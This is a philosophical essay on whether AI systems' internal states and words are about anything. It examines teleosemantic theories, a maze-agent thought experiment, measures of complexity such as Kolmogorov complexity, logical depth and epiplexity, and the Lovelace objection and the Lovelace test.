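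Williams points out that these models could be relying on patterns in text, which mirror geography. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the internal states' match with real geography and their match with text patterns separately, and see which change affected performance more. This should be possible wherever geography and text patterns differ. For instance, writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real geography, so their experiment doesn't settle which match the models rely on.

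### Functions and the possibility of error

Teleosemantics, the view that a state's function determines its meaning, is an attempt to explain how an internal state can be mistaken. A frog's brain may enter the same state when it sees a fly and when it sees a bee. If a state were about whatever causes it, this one would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong. But if the state's function is to detect flies, it can be mistaken when a bee causes it. The state keeps its function even when it fails, just as a stopped heart is still supposed to pump blood.

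*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, uses the heart to explain where functions come from. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to representations, so a state gets its function from whatever past states of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists.

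Dretske and Millikan developed this idea differently. Dretske started from information. Suppose a bird has an internal state that varies with the presence of a bitter kind of caterpillar. After the bird has eaten a few of these caterpillars, the state begins to control its behaviour because of what the state indicates. The state's function is then to indicate bitter caterpillars, and it is in error if a harmless caterpillar later triggers it.

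Millikan explained a state's meaning by starting with whatever uses the state. A honeybee's dance varies with the location of nectar, and other bees respond by flying to the corresponding place. This response helped bees in the past when there was nectar there, which explains why both the dance and the response survived. The dance is therefore about nectar in that location, and it is wrong if there is none, whatever caused the bee to dance.

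Teleosemantics ties meaning to goals more closely than the other theories do, but it does not support the second premise as a general claim. The heart has a function and adjusts to changing conditions, beating faster when someone climbs the stairs, so it is part of a goal-directed process in the weaker sense. Yet nobody thinks the heart has states about blood. For Millikan, something with a function has intentionality only if it serves that function by means of a mapping onto states of affairs, as the bee's dance does.

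Language models have no evolutionary history, but training may be an adequate substitute. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training keeps weights that reduce error much as natural selection keeps traits that improve fitness. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, since both processes establish what counts as normal or abnormal performance. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), theories that rely solely on evolutionary history will struggle with language models, but Nicholas Shea's looser version, which allows functions to come from learning by feedback as well as from natural selection, can avoid the problem.

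Even the looser version makes meaning depend on the past, with the strange result that two identical systems can differ in whether their states are about anything. Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman talks and acts exactly like the original, but on a strict teleosemantic theory none of his states is about anything, because he has no history of selection. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model, the two models would give the same answers and respond identically to every probe and intervention, but on such a theory only the trained one would have states about the world.

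Some philosophers take this kind of result as a reason to reject the theory, while its defenders accept it. If the defenders are right, an AI system's intentionality is not obvious from its behaviour, because nobody can tell that it has intentionality by watching it work, or even by examining its activations, without also knowing where it came from.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a further difficulty. Teleosemantics explains what a state is about within a system that is already organised to use such states. It was not meant to explain how a system without representations comes to be organised that way. Someone who hopes that giving a machine a goal will give its states meaning is asking for the second kind of explanation.

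### What is a state that marks the exit about?

Suppose developers train a language-model agent to escape mazes. The agent reads a map on which the letter E marks the exit and outputs one move at a time. When it reaches the exit, the training program records a reward of 1 and adjusts the weights accordingly. Researchers later find an internal state that marks one square of the maze. When they change which square it marks, the agent heads for the new one.

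During training, the marked square contained the exit, reaching it produced the reward, and text with such a map was likely to continue with a move towards it. The state could therefore mean "the exit is here", "reward is available here" or "the next token is a move in this direction". These interpretations differ over when the agent is making a mistake:

| Situation after training | If the state is about the exit | If it is about the reward | If it is about the next token |
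|---|---|---|---|
| The exit is on the marked square, but nobody gives rewards any more | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| The marked square has a false door, which a faulty program rewards | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| The map is wrong, and the exit and the reward are both elsewhere | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

The agent marks the square and walks towards it in all three situations, so watching the agent does not show which interpretation is right. A teleosemanticist would look at its training instead.

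The agent's internal states need not be about the reward just because the reward directly determined how its weights changed. Frogs that caught flies had more offspring, which is why the habit of snapping at flies spread, yet hardly anyone would say that a frog's states are about its offspring. The frog achieved that outcome by keeping track of flies, and the agent likewise obtained the reward by keeping track of something in the maze.

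Williams uses a language model's training history to decide whether its task is to predict the next token. In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write that it is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. In pretraining, a false continuation counts as a success if it matches what the writer wrote. When people later rate the model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, the truth of an answer can help explain why training favoured it.

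Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly argue that training on human feedback can connect a model's states to the world. They do not claim that such a model understands anything or has mental properties. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant kind of connection is reference to things in the world, but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

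Grindrod (2024) also objects, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, that pretraining produced most of the models' impressive abilities, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. This objection was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now that reinforcement learning is responsible for much of the progress in coding and mathematics. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that models have become more multimodal and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. In any case, on a theory that makes meaning depend on history, a small change in that history can matter a great deal.

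The final stage of the maze agent's training rewarded reaching the exit. A plausible continuation that led into a wall earned no reward, so the next token is also a poor candidate for what the agent's states are about. Even so, the whole system's task does not determine what each state inside it is about. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might contain an accurate record of the world's capitals, but adjust its answers when imitating someone bad at geography.

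The agent's state could still be about the letter E rather than the exit, since the letter was on the same square throughout training. Teleosemanticists disagree about a similar case in animals. Karen Neander holds that the relevant states in a toad are about small, dark, moving things, which the toad's visual system responds to. Shea holds that a frog's task is to catch flies, or perhaps food, because doing so kept the habit going. By analogy, the agent's state would probably be about the letter on the map under Neander's approach and about the exit under Shea's. The agent has the same goal either way, so knowing its goal is not enough to know what its state is about.

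### Representations and dispositions to act

A state can be about the exit without being a desire to reach it. It might only record where the exit is, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, rather than guide what the agent does, like the shopper's list. The argument from goals needs only a state about the goal, but attributing beliefs and desires to the agent requires more. Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence about stable dispositions to act is inconclusive.

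They find the best evidence for such dispositions in coding agents, which divide a task into smaller ones, test their work and change their approach when a plan fails. Some older evidence comes from games. In one, a player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after it had been the player receiving offers.

On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that an agent gets its goals from a prompt and usually starts each session without memory of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, since a state can be about a goal that someone else set, and Millière and Buckner mention agents that developers have given memory.

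The more serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to explain its behaviour as the pursuit of one goal by various means. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning a chess game or writing a poem. Another is that the model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs don't always match its beliefs.

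The idea of separate agents fits the argument from goals well, because an agent that exists for a single conversation could still have states about its goal. The claim that there is one underlying goal is harder to test, since almost any answer might please someone. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest studying whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes. If it doesn't, a state representing the game's aim may not guide the model's behaviour consistently enough to count as a desire.

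### Meaning in a model's words

Grindrod applies theories of language instead of theories of mind to argue that a model's words might be about things even if its internal states are not. If an ant happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, the marks mean nothing, because the history of those words does not help explain why the ant made them. Grindrod thinks language models differ from the ant in this respect.

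The argument uses Millikan's account of how words get their functions. People keep using a word because it reliably does something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence, for instance, is to give the hearer a belief. It does this through a mapping between the sentence and a possible state of affairs, which gives the sentence its truth conditions. Each use of the sentence inherits its function from earlier uses, so the speaker doesn't need any special intention at the time.

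A language model learns from a vast record of people's earlier uses of words. Grindrod argues that training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word, including the word's function, and that these factors help explain why the model produces it. A program that only picks the word that most often follows the previous one would not be sensitive to these factors, because its analysis is too shallow.

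Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's account of names. Some speakers know the person or thing a name refers to and can add to the information others associate with it. Other speakers can only use information they have picked up, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Language models are in the second group for every name, but they can still use the names.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) objects that this would not show that the model has mental states, because Millikan's theory leaves open whether a model maps words to things intentionally. The objection is correct, but Grindrod does not claim otherwise, and argues that a model with only pretraining fails to meet plausible conditions for mental intentionality.

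The word "intentionally" could also mislead here. A bee presumably does not match its dance to the location of nectar on purpose, but on Millikan's theory the dance is still about the nectar. Likewise, a model's words could be about something even if the model does not deliberately map them to anything. If Grindrod's argument succeeds, the words have their meaning because of how people have used them, whether or not the model is pursuing a goal.

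### Are functions from training borrowed?

Developers chose the mazes, the map symbols and the reward. If the agent's state is about the exit only because of those choices, its aboutness may be derived, like a road sign's. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems their functions.

However, people can influence a state's meaning either by interpreting it, as they do with a road sign, or by setting up a process that gives it a function. A road sign's meaning would change if everyone agreed to read it differently. But on a theory that appeals to training history, the agent's state would still be about the exit even if everyone agreed to read it as marking dead ends. Similarly, breeders chose which dogs to mate because they wanted help with sheep, but what a sheepdog sees when it sees a sheep does not depend on how the breeder interprets the dog.

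Dennett went further and argued that human intentionality is borrowed in the same way. He began with the "two-bitser", a vending machine that someone ships to Panama and whose intentionality is plainly derived. He then asked readers to imagine wanting to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. They can sleep in a capsule until then, but the capsule needs energy and protection for hundreds of years. The safest plan is to put it inside a robot that can move around, find fuel and avoid danger.

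The owner will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own decisions. It will have to compete with some robots that have similar missions and cooperate with others. It will set itself new goals in pursuit of its main one, and some of them may turn out badly for the owner. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. Believers in original intentionality must still say that all of the robot's intentionality is derived, because its only purpose was to protect the person who built it.

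Dennett replied that people are in the same position. Drawing on Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes, he argued that natural selection shaped human brains because they helped genes persist, much as the owner designed the robot to keep the owner alive. If the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, human intentionality is derived too. If people's states are really about things despite this history, a similar history can't show that the robot's states are not.

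Someone who agrees with Searle can object that natural selection has no mind. A road sign gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about roads, but genes have no thoughts that could give human mental states their meaning. On this view, human intentionality is original, while the robot's is derived from its designer's purpose. Searle also holds that functions exist only relative to an observer. The heart causes blood to circulate, but calling circulation its function adds a judgment that survival matters. If he is right, no history of selection or training could give a state original intentionality, in a machine or in an animal.

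The point about natural selection is a fair criticism of the word "borrowed", but it does not show that a designer's involvement makes a state's aboutness derived. If people discovered that an engineer from another planet had designed the first human beings to carry out some project, a thirsty person's desire would still be about a drink. Searle could agree, because he thinks thirst gets its intentionality from what the brain does, not from where the brain came from. But then he cannot rule out original intentionality in an AI system merely because people designed it or chose its goals, and he needs to argue instead that what the machine does is not enough.

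## Whether a program's output can be more complex than its input

The argument from complexity does not require AI systems to have goals. Its first premise is that some AI systems produce outputs more complex than their inputs. A chatbot that answers a one-line prompt with three pages seems to be an example. The premise may be true or false depending on the measure of complexity, and on whether the input is only the prompt or also includes the program, the weights and any random numbers. Mathematicians have proved that, on a standard measure of a single text's complexity, the complexity of a program's output can exceed that of the program and its input together by no more than a constant. On some other measures, the output can be far more complex than both together.

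### Kolmogorov complexity and its limit

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A string without any pattern has a complexity close to its own length because the program has to contain essentially the whole string.

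Now suppose a program f takes x as its input and prints f(x). Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

To see why, take the shortest program that prints x and the shortest program for f, and add a few lines that run the first and pass its result to the second. The combined program prints f(x) and has length K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is the length of the added lines, which are the same for every x and f. The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than this one.

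Claude Shannon's older theory of information has a similar limit, but it applies to random sources, not to single strings. The entropy H of a source is the average number of bits needed to record what it produces, and for any deterministic program f,

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

Each input leads to exactly one output, so a program can have fewer possible outputs than inputs but not more. Suppose a program takes the roll of a fair die as input and prints a different novel for each of the six results. The roll has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and so does the choice of novel. But the novel may have a Kolmogorov complexity of a million bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) make the same point in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* about a source with two possible messages, whose entropy is at most one bit however complex each message is.

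The die supplied little of the novel's complexity. The rest was in the program, which had to contain all six books. Someone who saw only the die and the novel might conclude that a tiny input had produced a very complex output.

### A million cells from an eight-bit rule

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule consists of eight bits, one for each combination, and there are 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Under rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour turns black if it or its right neighbour is black. A cell with a black left neighbour turns black only if it and its right neighbour are both white.

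If Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious regularity. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counts 500,768 black cells and 499,232 white ones in the first million. A million fair coin flips would be at least that uneven about one time in eight. Wolfram first saw the pattern almost forty years earlier and still wonders how something so simple can produce something so complex.

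By Kolmogorov's measure, the column is not very complex. It takes a million bits to write out, but a program that prints it needs only the eight bits of the rule, at most 20 bits for the number of steps, and general instructions for running an automaton. A programmer can write those instructions in a few hundred characters, so the whole program is a few thousand bits long, less than one per cent of the length of the column. The program is still longer than the eight-bit rule, but the rule cannot produce the column without the instructions.

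### A short prompt and a long reply

Suppose a user sends a language model a prompt of 20 tokens and gets a reply of 2,000. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, to write down, so the prompt is about 332 bits long. A sampling program picks each token of the reply at random, using the model's probabilities. Suppose these choices add one bit of entropy per token on average, the same as a coin flip. The average complexity of a source's output is at least about equal to the source's entropy, so the reply has an expected complexity of roughly 2,000 bits or more, which is greater than the length of the prompt.

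It does not exceed all the inputs together. Anyone with the weights and the sampling program could reproduce the reply from the prompt and a record of the random choices, which come to about 2,332 bits. The weights are much larger. A model with 20 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 320 billion bits. In full, the limit is

K(reply) ≤ K(prompt) + K(weights) + K(random choices) + K(sampling program) + c.

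Some systems always pick the most probable token, so they make no random choices. Such a system could still give a complex reply to a short request for the first chapter of *Moby-Dick*, but the complexity would come from its weights. For an agent, the results of its tools also count as input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the random numbers used in sampling come, in practice, from a pseudorandom generator, a program that calculates them from a short starting number called a seed. The 2,000 bits of chance may therefore come from a seed of 64 bits.

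Comparisons with a prompt this short are also unreliable. Changing the programming language can change the measured complexity by up to the length of a program that translates between the two languages. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett says that a related measure of his becomes reasonably robust only for messages longer than such programs, which are typically a few thousand bits long. The prompt is only 332 bits long.

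No one could prove that a particular reply is highly complex. Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it. Most long strings do exceed the limit, but an unknown short program might print the one in question. So it is reasonable to believe that long replies are usually more complex than short prompts, but nobody can tell that a particular reply is more complex than its prompt just by understanding the claim.

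### Random bits are cheap

A program can score higher than any language model on Kolmogorov complexity by printing random bits. If it prints a million coin flips, the chance that their complexity is at least 20 bits below a million is less than one in a million. Charles Bennett therefore says that Kolmogorov complexity is best understood as a measure of randomness. Organised things usually have less of it than random strings of the same length, because their parts have to work together. In his view, much of a genome's complexity consists of "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different.

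Coin flips raise the complexity of an output without adding information about a particular subject. Mutual information measures how much shorter the description of one string becomes when another is available. *Algorithmic Statistics*, a paper on separating the regularities in data from noise, proves that processing a string cannot increase its mutual information with a second string by more than about the complexity of the processing program. Adding coin flips can increase it by d bits only with a probability of around 2⁻ᵈ or less, so the chance of gaining 20 bits is at most about one in a million.

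This limit matters more for intentionality than the limit on complexity does, at least on an informational theory of meaning. If a chatbot's reply agrees with last year's census of Lagos, the agreement almost certainly came from the prompt, the weights or a tool. Random sampling could increase the reply's Kolmogorov complexity, but that would not help explain the agreement.

### Von Neumann on machines that build better machines

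Most people who call a machine complicated mean roughly that it can do difficult things. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in this sense in lectures in the late 1940s. He observed that machines usually make things less complicated than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the bolts it makes, and it seems that any machine able to build another must contain a complete plan of it and the means to carry it out. Yet animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some have had far more complicated descendants. Von Neumann asked how machines could do the same.

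Von Neumann's design has three parts and a tape. A constructor reads a description on the tape and builds whatever it describes from a supply of components. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself that can also copy itself.

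The tape can also describe an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. If a random error changes that part of the description, the offspring gets a different device, and later generations inherit the change because the copier duplicates the altered tape. But an error in the description of the constructor will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Barry McMullin (2000), in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argues that von Neumann's real problem was how complication can grow, and that self-reproduction, which people often take to be the purpose of his design, was part of the solution. In McMullin's reading, the important feature is that one constructor can build from a vast range of descriptions. Small inheritable changes to the description tape can then lead from simple machines to much more complicated ones without anyone redesigning the constructor.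 The design makes such a path possible but does not guarantee that any machines will follow it.

Kolmogorov's limit still applies when a machine copies itself with errors. The offspring's complexity can exceed the parent's by at most the information in the copying errors plus a constant. Those errors are as easy to produce as coin flips, but a few matter because they let the new machine do something its parent could not. Nothing in the parent needs to have been about that ability.

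### Logical depth

Charles Bennett wanted a measure that scored a million zeros and a million coin flips low, but living things and what they leave behind high. He recommended logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) uses Occam's razor to defend choosing the shortest program, not the fastest. When nobody knows what produced a complicated pattern, the best guess is a program about as short as any that could have produced it.

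A program slightly longer than the shortest might run much faster, so Bennett refined the definition. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), one early version used the time needed by a program no more than s bits longer than the shortest. The version in "Complexity in the Universe" considers every program that prints the string. Suppose someone feeds a computer random bits and it runs them as a program. P(x) is the probability that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. The string is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

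Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 10, a random program that prints x has less than a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing within t steps, so x is very unlikely to have come from a short computation.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. Coin flips are shallow too, because the only practical way to print them is to copy them out, which is quick. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate pi and print only those digits. That takes much longer than copying them out, so these digits may be deep, though Bennett notes that nobody had proved it.

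Computation can increase depth, but only slowly. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a quick process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. Rule 30 seems to be a case of slow growth. Computing every cell in the pattern for a million rows takes a trillion cell updates, and "Randomness, Information, and Complexity" gives the central column of a similar pattern as an example of a string that is presumably deep, though someone might find a shortcut for computing it. One of the questions for which Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 was whether computing the nth cell of Rule 30's central column must take at least on the order of n steps.

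A language model's reply may be deep even if the model wrote it in seconds, since one deep object can quickly give rise to another. Bennett's example is the pull-tab of a beer can he found on the ground outside his hotel. The tab was worthless, but it was so unlikely to exist except as a by-product of evolution and civilisation that it probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. The depth of a reply may likewise come from the training run, or from the human writing the model learned from. Depth is evidence of a long history, but it does not show that a reply is about anything, since the pull-tab also had a long history and was not about anything.

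### Epiplexity

Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor logical depth depends on how much computing power an observer has. Finzi and colleagues argue that this makes them poor measures of what a learner can get out of data. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the result has low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator are enough to print it. But if the generator is as secure as cryptographers hope, an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed could not distinguish the result from coin flips. For that observer, a deterministic program has turned 256 unpredictable bits into almost a million.

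Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to measure the structure in data, as opposed to this kind of unpredictability. An observer who can compute for no longer than a time T looks for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The best program minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to specify the data given its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The average number of bits it leaves to specify is the time-bounded entropy, or the part of the data that still looks random. A million coin flips have an epiplexity close to zero, because the best program gives each outcome a probability of one half. A row of alternating zeros and ones has little epiplexity and little entropy.

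Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers train neural networks on the data. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's error on each new batch exceeds its final error. If the errors on five batches are 8, 5, 4, 4 and 4 bits, the estimate is (8 − 4) + (5 − 4) = 5 bits. The estimate is low if the network learns nothing or immediately learns all there is to learn, and high if it improves steadily for a long time. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's outputs, typically gives estimates several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same order.

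In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave networks the starting row of a 64-cell cellular automaton and had them predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated the epiplexity of 100 million tokens of such data for three rules.

| Rule | What the rule does | How the networks did | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Shifts the row one cell and swaps the colours at each step | Learned it quickly | Low | Low |
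| 30 | Produces rows that look random | Made no progress | High | Close to zero |
| 54 | Produces patterns that move and interact | Kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

Each rule is eight bits long, and each automaton ran for the same number of steps. Only rule 54 produced much that the networks could learn.

Conway's Game of Life helps explain where the structure comes from. On a grid of cells, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce blocks that stay still, gliders that travel across the grid, and guns that keep firing gliders. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less has to learn the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. A program that contains all this is longer than the rules.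 Finzi and colleagues expect the number of useful kinds of object to keep growing with the size of the grid. They offer the Game of Life as an illustration, not an experiment, and have not proved that it meets their formal definition of emergence.

Their experimental evidence for emergence comes from rule 54. Networks had to predict the row after 64 steps, either directly or by first writing out every fourth row. As the researchers allowed more computation, the direct predictors improved and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning more about the moving patterns. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to run the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program. The automaton was the same throughout, so the direct predictors needed the structure they learned only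 because they lacked the computation to run the full calculation.

A network may also need a procedure that the program behind its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols, using a table of probabilities to choose each next symbol from eight options. Finzi and colleagues hid part of the table from the networks, which learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence. The program had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when the researchers hid part of the table than when they hid all or none of it.

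Even rearranging data can increase epiplexity. When the researchers trained networks on records of chess games, putting the final position before the moves instead of after them raised both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. A program can make this change in a few lines, and it adds no facts about the games. But the networks then had to infer how a game might have reached the final position. After further training, they were also significantly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles.

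What counts as input also matters in *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets. The paper considers a simulator that generates artificial price histories. A learner who sees only the prices may have a lot of structure to discover, but the epiplexity of the same data can drop sharply if the learner is also given the simulator's code.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, seems to have produced something complex from a simple input. It learned chess from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. It played against itself, using a neural network to guide its search for moves. Training adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search selected, and AlphaZero came to play better than any person. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can implement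 the training method, while the finished network has tens of millions of weights. They ask where the information in those weights came from.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the random choices in training came from a seed, then the rules of the game, the training program and the seed are enough to reproduce every weight in a game-playing system, so the weights have low complexity however many there are. Perfect play also has low complexity, because a short program could follow every possible game to its end and work backwards to the best move, though it would take far too long to run.

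Finzi and colleagues reply that, for anyone with limited computing power, having a description of AlphaZero is different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours. They think the computation itself produced the information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly describes running a physics simulation as turning implicit structure into a form that people can use. This view seems right, and it supports the first premise better than the length of a chatbot's reply does. The rules of chess may determine which openings are sound, as axioms determine the theorems that AI systems have proved, but a player can know the rules without knowing which openings are sound. Computation can therefore give people information they did not have before, whether or not they accept Lovelace's objection that machines originate nothing.

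### Simple automata with the same gains

The argument from complexity also needs the premise that only a system's own intentionality could account for the gain. If so, anything that produces such a gain must have intentionality. But each of these measures also finds a gain in something much simpler than an AI system:

| Measure | Gain in an AI system | Gain in something simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity, with only the prompt as input | A long reply to a short prompt | A program that prints a million coin flips on request |
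| Von Neumann's complication | A model that helps to build a more capable one | A self-copying machine with a lucky error on its tape |
| Logical depth | Weights that took a long training run to produce | The middle column of rule 30, if there is no shortcut |
| Epiplexity | AlphaZero's network | Rule 54 on a row of 64 cells |

Nobody thinks that a row of 64 cells has beliefs or desires, or that its colours are about anything except to the people who interpret them. Its gain in complexity must therefore have another explanation, such as chance, a long computation or an observer's limited resources. Such explanations could also apply to AI systems.

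If intentionality required a certain gain in complexity, any threshold low enough to include a chatbot would probably also include some large but mindless automaton. AI systems may gain far more complexity than a row of cells, but simple systems can gain more just by getting bigger. The coin-flipping program can print a trillion flips, and rule 30 can run for longer. If Finzi and colleagues are right about the Game of Life, a larger grid will give a limited observer more to learn.

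The Game of Life complicates this reply because it can carry out any computation. A large enough grid could run a language model, and anyone who thinks the model has intentionality may well say the same of the grid. That would be reasonable, but it would depend on which program the grid was running. A grid of the same size filled with scattered gliders might become much more complex without running such a program.

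A better objection is that the structure in the rule 54 experiment belongs to the network, not the automaton. The cells just follow their rule, while the network learns about gliders, so perhaps the network has states about gliders. On a structural or teleosemantic theory, it may. But suppose the gliders had come from a huge program in which someone had written out every type of glider and every collision by hand. The network could then be simpler than the program that produced its data, so there would be no gain in complexity, yet there would be as much reason as before to say that its states are about gliders.

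## Whether results no human intended show intentionality

The argument from complexity also needs the premise that no human intended what the machine added. Ada Lovelace denied something close to this in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. People had to know the method, but they could use the engine to find results they did not already know. For example, her notes mention about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and she expected the engine to eliminate mistakes in such calculations.

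### Surprise and origination

Alan Turing (1950) took up the remark a century later, in the paper that proposed his test of machine intelligence. He considered one version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise people. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection rested on the fallacy that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

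Turing, for example, wrote every step of a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Yet he defied anyone to study its replies and predict the answer to a number they had not tried.

Nobody writes every step that a learning machine follows. Turing expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, as the developers of language models are today. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher.

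Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that surprising people is different from originating something. A rainbow may surprise someone, and a friend's original theorem may surprise no one. Turing's surprises were also trivial, because they came only from his limited ability to calculate. AlphaGo's move 37 was a more important kind of surprise, since it made experts rethink how they understood Go.

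Even so, Delacroix holds that AlphaGo did not originate anything. In this view, the move was one of many the rules allow, and the originators were the experts who saw what it implied for strategy. To originate something, a person must interpret other people's expectations well enough to challenge them while remaining intelligible, and the result must have some future, for example by starting a new practice. The point about the rules is weak, since the rules also allowed every move Lee Sedol made. Delacroix is right to separate surprise from origination, but origination is not a test of intentionality either. A painter whose work burns before anyone sees it has started no practice, but the painter's thoughts were still about the scene on the canvas.

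### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted to test for origination instead of conversation. They complained that Turing's test rewards trickery, since the builders of conversational programs know very well that they have only fooled people. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, lists the conditions of the test they proposed:

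- The system produces some output.
- It does so by a process that it can repeat, not through a fluke hardware error.
- The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

Turing's Manchester program fails the test because he could have explained every reply. Riedl mentions a criticism that every system must fail, since anyone able to build one could also explain its output, given enough time. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) comes close to the opposite conclusion, saying that generative neural networks are nearer to passing because they learn without an expert behind them who could explain what they produce.

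The disagreement comes from the word "explain". The developers of a language model can explain how they trained it, and with enough patience they could trace every multiplication between a prompt and a reply. If that counts as an explanation, no model passes the test. But developers usually cannot say why the weights produce one reply and not another. If an explanation must also cover that, almost any reply is enough to pass, even a mistake such as miscounting the letters in a word.

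A system could also pass this test one year and fail it the next without changing, because its designers had learned more about how it works. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a Sokoban network builds its plans, and their explanation did not change the network. The test measures how much designers know about a system, which is poor evidence about whether the system's states are about anything.

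Bringsjord does not accept that opaque networks pass. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview on a site that argues for human exceptionalism, he grants that defenders of such networks could claim they meet the condition about what designers can explain. But he says that a task like playing Go is mathematically simple, and that people can define perfect play even if they cannot follow how a program approximates it. He would take notice of a machine that wrote the right sort of novel without any stored passages. This restriction may be sensible for a test of creativity, but it replaces the condition about explanation with one about how hard a task is to define.

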